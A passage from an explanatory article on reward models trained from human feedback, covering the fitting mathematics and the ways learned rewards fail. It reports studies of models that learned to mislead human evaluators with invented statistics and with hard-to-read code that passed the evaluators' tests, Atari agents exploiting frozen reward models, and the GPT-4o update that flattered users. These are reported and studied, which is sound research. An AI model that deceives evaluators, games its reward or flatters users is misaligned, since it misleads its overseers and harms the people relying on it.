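# Reward Models Learned from Human Feedback: How They Fail and What Robustness They Need

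## How a reward function is learned from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to give numerical scores that match their choices. The system then trains to score highly. Researchers first scaled the method up on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, and large AI companies still collect human comparisons for their newest models. Because the reward model is estimated from a limited number of judgements, it can overrate some behaviours, and the system can learn any of them.

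### Why people learn a reward instead of writing one

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. The system's policy gives a probability to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The same scheme fits a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, treats the prompt *x* as the situation and the whole response *y* as the action, so the policy π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of answering *x* with *y*.

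A video game has a score that can serve as the reward, but most tasks don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures a clean table will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. People can instead demonstrate tasks they are able to do, but few can show a many-jointed robot with a non-human body how to move. Having a person score the system's behaviour directly as it learns would take too much of their time, because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

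A learned reward reduces the human time needed, because people judge only a small sample of behaviour (under 1% of the system's interactions in the 2017 experiments) and the reward model scores the rest. With text, the lack of a right answer is a bigger difficulty than the number of hours. Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as politeness, tone or harmlessness seldom reduce to one correct response, and that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

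The true reward is the score that the people concerned would give an outcome if they judged it correctly. Nobody observes it directly, but people's choices are evidence about it, and the reward model is an estimate based on that evidence.

### Collecting choices and fitting the scores

The 2017 method ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted and produced recordings. Software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recordings and showed them to a person, who marked one clip as better, marked the two as equally good, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair went unused. A neural network fitted its scores to all the choices so far, while the policy kept training against the latest scores. The contractors who made the comparisons had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took an average of three to five seconds per pair.

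Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. On the simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the true reward totals, probably because those totals varied widely in size. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

Language model developers apply the same method to text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; still under revision in November 2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a text-predicting model on example questions and answers. They then sample several answers to each prompt and have people rank them. OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The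 reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer.

To connect scores with choices, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

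$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, so the chance that the person prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving an estimate of how often the stronger one wins.

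Fitting runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison, with *y*_c the chosen answer and *y*_r the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

and training changes the reward model's parameters to make the average loss as small as possible. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if the person chose the second. The pressure on the two scores is proportional to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice, so a surprising choice moves them more (0.73 against 0.27 here). If 73 people out of 100 prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest when the scores lie almost exactly 1 apart. Shares of votes thus become distances between scores.

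People sometimes press the wrong button even in an obvious case, but the formula implies that they become practically unanimous once the gap in scores is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps any predicted preference below 95%. The usual procedure also ignores how strongly a person prefers one answer. Meta added a term for preference strength to the loss for its Llama 2 models but, according to Lambert, dropped it in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

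### Why a score has no absolute level

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Scores of 2 and 1, of 102 and 101, and of −7 and −8 all imply the same 73%, so no number of comparisons can tell these cases apart. With language models the freedom is larger still. People compare answers to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant *c*(*x*) to the scores for every prompt, and it would cancel each time:

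$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The size of the unit does matter, because doubling every score would change the predicted 73% to 88%, which would not match the data.

Developers set the overall level of the scores by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, shifted them to average zero. This does no harm when a language model is trained against the scores, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes every policy's result by the same amount. It matters when someone reads a score as an absolute grade. If both answers to a prompt are harmful, the less harmful one gets the higher score, and the scores do not show the point below which an answer is unacceptable. They also do not show whether acting was better than doing nothing, unless doing nothing was among the options people compared.

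### Training the policy against the reward model

Once the reward model exists, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Developers rarely let this run freely. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy which maximises an imperfect reward model and nothing else may drift far from its starting point and exploit the model's weaknesses. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for drift:

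$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big].$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, and τ sets how heavily drift counts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference:

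$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats with natural logarithms or in bits with base-2 logarithms. For example, if the reference gives two possible answers equally often and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so in practice the software computes the log-ratio on the answers that the policy produces.

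The objective has an exact solution, which makes the effect of the penalty easy to see:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If the reference gives the two earlier answers, with scores 2 and 1, equally often, the trained policy gives the first 73% of the time with τ = 1, 88% with τ = 0.5, and almost always with τ = 0.1. An answer that the reference never gives still has probability zero, whatever its score.

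Rearranging the same equation gives the score in terms of the policy: *r*(*x*, *y*) equals τ log(π*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a developer can fit the policy directly to people's choices without training a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, introduced in 2023, does this, and Lambert describes how open-source developers adopted it from late 2023. The reward is then implicit in the policy, though people's comparisons still determine it.

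A simpler way to use a reward model leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-*n* sampling, the developer draws *n* answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Selection becomes stronger as *n* grows. If the policy gives a particular answer once in a hundred attempts and the reward model scores it above all others, best-of-16 returns it about 15% of the time and best-of-100 about 63%. If that high score is a mistake, users see the overrated answer more often than they would without selection.

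Both procedures produce a different mix of answers from the one people judged. A reward model's training distribution consists of the examples it trained on and their frequencies, with certain prompts and answers from certain versions of a policy. An input that is absent from that distribution, or very rare in it, is out of distribution, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift the mix, provided that the reference policy, or one much like it, wrote the answers people compared. Christiano and colleagues instead updated the training distribution by collecting new comparisons throughout training. They had found that a policy trained against a reward model fitted only to early comparisons could behave bizarrely. They also preferred to ask people about pairs on which several separately fitted reward predictors disagreed, but they called this rule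 crude, and it made results worse on some tasks.

### From a working method to a research programme

The 2017 results suggested that the approach could work across different kinds of task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward, although each result with human feedback came from a single run. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The researchers also taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips and land upright, a task for which they had no written reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. For the Atari games, they estimated that labelling cost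 about 36 US dollars, compared with 25 for computing.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the technique into a plan for making AI systems act as their users intend. It divides the problem into learning what to achieve, which the reward model handles, and learning how to achieve it, which reinforcement learning handles. The user only has to recognise a good outcome, and the algorithm works out which of many earlier actions led to it, so the system can come to outperform the person who trains it. The division also lets a developer check separately whether the reward model matches the user's intentions and whether the policy does what the reward model rewards.

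The plan rests on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn what users intend "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues support this by observing that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning can already handle concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They concede that current models perform poorly on inputs outside the training distribution and can be fooled by small deliberate changes to an input, but they do not think either fact contradicts the assumption. The assumption does not specify which answers the model must judge accurately, and this matters because a reward model can be accurate on the answers that people compared but wrong on the answers that a trained policy later finds.

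The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare answer can be as hard as working it out. Judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to write. For outcomes too complex for an unaided person to judge, they propose using systems trained in this way to help people judge the next system.

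The paper also argues that a suitable reward function must exist. If any acceptable course of behaviour exists, a function that rewards only acceptable behaviour is a correct reward function. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how to find that function from a finite set of comparisons, and the paper does not promise that the plan will succeed. It also leaves aside whose preferences a system should follow when people disagree.

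### Where developers use learned rewards now

In early 2023, people used the later stages of language model training to mean mostly RLHF, which is now one component among several. Lambert assigns it the qualities that are hard to quantify, chiefly style, tone and other subtle preferences, and assigns mathematics, programming and similar work to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses software to check the result, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on a program. Most of the innovation and a growing share of the computing power have gone into this method since late 2024.

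Documents from the large laboratories are consistent with that picture, though they give limited detail. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, names reward modelling as a stage of training and includes human preference data in the training material. It also reports a new focus on verifiable rewards and on "model-based generative rewards", which come from a language model that writes out its verdict. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) also mentions human preference data. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that paid workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but its description of the training process does not specify whether a reward model learns from those selections. These documents are therefore stronger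 evidence that human comparisons are still used than of how each company uses them.

Google also sells the method to its customers. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that tunes a model on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. It recommends the service for subjective preferences that are hard to define. For creative writing, where objective measures are hard to find, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* suggests a reward that may draw on human feedback or expert evaluation.

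AI judges now do part of the work between these two areas, mainly because human comparisons are so expensive. A developer gives a language model instructions, a prompt and two answers, and asks which answer is better, much as they would ask a person. Lambert reports that these judges tend to do worse than conventional reward models on reward model benchmarks, which is a reason to keep training conventional ones.

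A written rubric makes the judge's task more specific by listing separate criteria for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows how little direct human judgement such a system may need. Mid-sized language models often fail to apply a complicated rubric reliably, so the researchers trained one to do it. They had several frontier models score each sample answer independently and used the median score on each criterion as the label. The judge was rewarded separately for using the required output format and for agreeing with the labels. People's preferences reach this reward model only through the rubric and what the frontier models had already learned. Taking the median removes the occasional mistake of a single model but keeps any mistake that most of them share.

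## How errors enter the reward model

A reward model can overrate an answer for four reasons. The people who compared answers may have judged wrongly. The model may have learned to reward a cue that usually accompanies good answers, such as length, instead of quality. People may have chosen something as a step towards a goal, and the model may then reward that step even when it doesn't serve the goal. Finally, the comparisons may not determine how to score answers unlike those people compared. These errors often occur together, but collecting more comparisons helps with only some of them.

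### People reward what looks right

Random rating mistakes do little harm. They pull the predicted preferences towards 50%, but with enough comparisons the better answer still gets the higher score. Mistakes that most raters share are worse, because the fitting procedure gives the higher score to whichever answer the majority chose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction. They then agree with one another, so a quality check based on agreement does not catch their mistakes.

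*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a policy trains on such judgements. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

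For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, and the other on people's evaluations of arguments on this kind of task. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried human judge by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts did with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

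Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, on 250 problems per task. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know which model had produced an answer. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts a great deal:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
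|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems do not explain the rise. Carelessness does not explain it either, since the evaluators spent as much time on answers from the trained models as on those from the untrained ones, or slightly more. Their comments suggest that the trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The trained models' faulty programs were also harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

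When the researchers rewarded actual correctness in a control run, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, but it does not separate the raters' mistakes from errors the reward models added. The models were also small by present standards, with about seven billion parameters, and raters with more time or better tools might have done better. Rushed labelling cannot fully explain the result, however, because the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit.

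### Cues that accompany quality

A reward model can learn the wrong criteria even from correct judgements. The loss measures only how well the model's scores predict people's choices. Any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones helps to lower the loss, whether or not anyone chose an answer because of that feature.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of human comparisons. If the additions are independent, the phrase appears only in the chosen answer in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%. A reward model with no other information would give the phrase a bonus of log 16, or about 2.8 points, and so predict a 94% chance that an answer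 with the phrase is preferred to one without it.

The researchers then tested a standard reward model on pairs where the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers. The model ranked 59.2% of these pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for a model trained and tested on the original data. The set-up exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers had also trained the underlying language model to use the phrase, and few natural cues are as strong.

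Length is the best-known natural cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets. This is often justified, because a thorough answer needs more words. But a model that has learned to score longer answers higher will also reward padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar bias towards bullet points and numbered lists, even where ordinary prose would suit the question better.

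Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such biases in five reward models, four of which were at or near the top of a standard benchmark. They used school mathematics problems so that they could vary an answer's length without changing whether it was correct. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). The oldest model did no better than chance when lengths were similar but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove this bias, marked down long answers instead, sometimes enough to put a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

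All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and when two answers were equally wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher.

Removing a cue is difficult because it usually carries some real information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing the data by length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting for length can shift weight onto related cues, particularly confidence and agreement with the user.

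### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to endorse what a user believes, even when it is false. Reward models can learn it from raters who prefer answers that agree with the user. They can also learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality, because agreeing with a user who is right makes for a good answer. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly without a hint, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers could reduce length bias by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation, but the same method could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

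Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when biased judgements produce a biased reward. For a prompt *x* that contains a false belief, let *y*₁ be an answer that agrees with it and *y*₀ an answer that corrects it. Their measure of the raters' bias is the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer, taken over the answers that the policy gives before training:

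$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right].$$

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, agreeing answers receive the higher average score exactly when *B*(*x*) is positive. An agreeing answer can be preferred by a majority of raters in most comparisons and still score lower than the corrections do on average. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections, but only 1% prefer it to a tenth, which is outstanding. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the first nine comparisons and −4.60 for the tenth, so their average is slightly negative and the corrections have the higher average score.

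Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took a set of factual questions in which the user held a false belief, and for each one had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Because the language model was told to agree or correct, its answers may differ from those a chatbot would give without such instructions.

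Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot users do both when they rate answers in their own conversations, and such ratings contributed to a well-documented failure in April 2025.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user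 ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

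Over the weekend it became clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. Its concerns included risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because several changes were introduced together, the episode does not establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It does show that a trial measuring users' approval can have the same flaw as a reward based on that approval.

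### Means valued as ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to distinguish the reward of a state, which is how much a person wants it for its own sake, from its value, which also includes the reward expected later. Standard reward learning assumes that people compare clips of behavior by the reward within them. If people also consider what a clip will lead to, the learned reward includes some of the value.

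The paper shows how much damage this can do in an environment with three states:

- The waiting state has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The step has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward *M*, after which the system returns to the waiting state.

With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a system that always moves on earns about 0.97 per time step on average. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives the step 5 instead of −1. Staying on the step for ever then earns 5 per time step, while moving on earns only about 1.03, because the system spends nearly all its time waiting. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore stays on the step. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible, whereas never leaving the waiting state would earn 0.

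Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. They describe a learned reward *r̂* as mixing the true reward *r* with the value *V* to degree β if, after rescaling and shifting,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V, \qquad c>0,\quad 0<\beta\le 1.$$

No matter how small the minimum degree of mixing is, every policy that maximises *r̂* stays on the step if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

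Marklund and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward learning can produce the mixture. Suppose people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, and compare single moves from the same starting state. If the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the numerical example, the learned rewards for the waiting state, the step and the goal would be about 0, 97 and 99, although their true rewards are 0, −1 and 100. Longer clips give a blend of reward and value, and they expect this blend to cause severe misalignment too.

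These theorems cover one small environment, and by the paper's own account, their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases. The paper predicts problems wherever a system can seldom reach the best states but can easily remain in promising ones that bring little reward. The extended version (2025) offers some evidence from an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stopped at the top rung and stayed there. The extended version also gives the hypothetical example of an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute, and never builds up to the longer periods needed for a cure. A chatbot that receives one score per answer has less opportunity to linger in this way than an agent that works for hours.

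### Scores that the data leave open

A reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar answers even if it learns from perfect judgements, with no misleading cues and no confusion of means with ends. Suppose people compare only answers of 50 to 200 words and always prefer the longer one for good reasons. A scoring function that keeps rising beyond 200 words would fit these comparisons as well as one that falls beyond 200, so which one a developer gets depends on accidents of training.

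Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of such accidents. They trained the same kind of language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each language model, again varying the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes.

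On test data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones chose correctly 71.4% of the time (standard deviation 0.8 points) when judging summaries of Reddit posts, and 69.2% of the time (standard deviation 0.6 points) when judging a helpful assistant's replies. But when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, their picks differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still had much in common. When a policy was trained against one of the reward models, the models disagreed more about how to rank its answers, especially if the KL penalty was weak.

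Disagreement of this sort is at least a warning sign, and averaging several reward models reduces it. But reward models can also agree and be wrong. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists, so the comparisons showed no preference for them. After training against the average of five reward models, about half of the policy's replies contained lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The five models had extrapolated in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel, but the policy converges on whatever bias the members share.

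### A fault in the code

Training can also go wrong when the reward model is sound. During the experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the answers that people liked least. A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect kept the text close to natural language. The result was fluent text that the paper describes as "maximally bad output". The error was in the code rather than in learning from people, so a more accurate reward model would have made the output worse.

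### What more comparisons can cure

Collecting more comparisons from similar raters, over the same range of answers, reduces random error, because raters' slips average out and chance patterns in a small sample disappear. It can also weaken a misleading cue such as length. A larger dataset contains more pairs in which the longer answer is worse, and these help the model separate length from quality if raters judge them correctly.

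No amount of such data can correct a mistake that raters share or reveal which choices were only means to an end. These errors persist even in the proofs by Shapira and colleagues and Marklund and colleagues, which assume unlimited data. Correcting them requires different judgements, such as those from raters who have time to check the facts, or a better account of why people chose as they did.

When the existing comparisons don't determine some of the reward model's scores, developers need to collect comparisons of answers unlike those already compared. Christiano and colleagues did this by asking people for new comparisons throughout training. A developer who collects all the comparisons beforehand has to guess which unfamiliar answers the policy will later produce.

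## How optimisation finds the errors

Reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling both favour answers that the reward model scores highly, and overrated answers are especially common among the highest scores. Overrated answers therefore turn up more often than they would among ordinary answers, so the reward model's mistakes do more damage. As a developer optimises harder, the true reward often rises for a while and then falls. Researchers call optimisation past that turning point overoptimisation.

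### Why the highest scores are too high

Suppose an answer's score is its true reward plus a random error, and the errors average zero over all answers. The highest scores are still too high on average. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and most top answers score highly for both reasons.

In the simplest case, true rewards and errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. If an answer scores 4, its expected true reward is only 2, because the true reward and the error add up to 4 and each contributes half on average. If the variance is 1, a true reward of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true reward of 4 with no error, because values as high as 4 are very rare.

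Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for unequal variances. If *X* is the true reward and *Z* the error, both normal with an average of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the score is 4, the expected true reward is 3 when the errors have a third of the variance of the true rewards, and 1 when they have three times the variance.

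Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, and its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Choosing basketball players by height alone would produce the regressional effect. Height helps, but the tallest candidates would usually be worse at basketball than their height suggests.

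*Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses the basketball example, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to overcome, because developers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a high score. If all the errors have the same variance, the discount corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change how the answers rank. It can change the ranking if the reward model is less reliable on some answers than on others. For example, if true rewards have a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected true reward of 1, while an answer that scores 3 with an error variance of one third has an expected true reward of 2.25.

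Selecting on a noisy score still improves the result. With both variances equal to 1, the winner in best-of-16 sampling has an average score of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. In best-of-1,000 sampling, these figures are 4.58 and 2.29, so both the overestimate and the true reward are larger. A perfect reward model would do better, with an average true reward of 1.77 for 16 answers and 3.24 for 1,000.

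In the formula, a higher score always implies a higher expected true reward. Regressional Goodhart of this kind therefore makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so either the errors did not follow these assumptions or something else also contributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough, the answers with the highest scores can be worse than those scoring slightly lower.

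### Leaving the range where the score was right

The other main explanation is extremal Goodhart. Optimisation pushes the policy towards answers with extreme scores, and these may be so unlike ordinary answers that the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens.

In the first, the learned relationship was only an approximation, good enough for the cases that people had seen. Suppose again that people compare only answers of 50 to 200 words, and that the true reward of an answer *w* hundred words long is *w* − *w*²/8. A reward model might learn a straight line through the values at 50 and 200 words. Within that range the line is never wrong by more than about 0.07, but at 800 words it gives 5.6 when the true reward is 0. A policy trained against this line would keep lengthening its answers. Its true reward would rise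 to 2 at 400 words, then fall, dropping below zero after 800.

In the second, the relationship changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Someone who learned how readings relate to storm damage from moderate winds alone would learn the right relationship for those winds but still misjudge the damage from a hurricane.

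*Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. A developer can estimate how noisy a reward model is by testing it on more answers like those it was trained on. The same test gives little warning of extremal Goodhart, because behaviour may change sharply once optimisation is strong enough to produce answers outside that range.

### A frozen reward model in Atari games

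Video games offered an early way to observe this, because the game's own score can stand in for the true reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games using the method of Christiano and colleagues, along with recordings of an expert's play. In most of the experiments, software replaced the human judge and chose between clips by the points earned, so human mistakes could not explain a bad result.

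Each agent trained while new comparisons kept arriving, up to 6,800 in total. The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better than agents trained in the usual way in any of the nine games. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply as training went on while the game score collapsed.

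The reward models generally followed the game score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25 steps, which is under two seconds of play. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that agents could exploit this imprecise timing. For example, if the predicted reward arrives slightly before the event that earns the points, an agent might collect the reward repeatedly without ever completing the event. Comparisons also made it hard to learn the size of a reward, because a choice between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as one between clips worth 10 and 100.

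The original agents could also find errors in the reward model. But when an agent began to exploit one, clips of the new behaviour soon appeared among the comparisons, and the next update to the reward model could correct the error. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in performance during this training, but found lasting exploitation only after they froze the feedback.

The runs with human judges showed a different problem. In Pong and Breakout, hitting the ball is a means to winning points, but the judges cared more about the hits than the points. Under the resulting reward model, it was sometimes worth letting the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart.

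### Measuring the rise and fall

The Atari experiment showed that true reward can collapse, but gave no general way to predict when. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first extensive measurements with language models. Following the true reward closely would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. They defined the scores of this "gold" model as the true reward.

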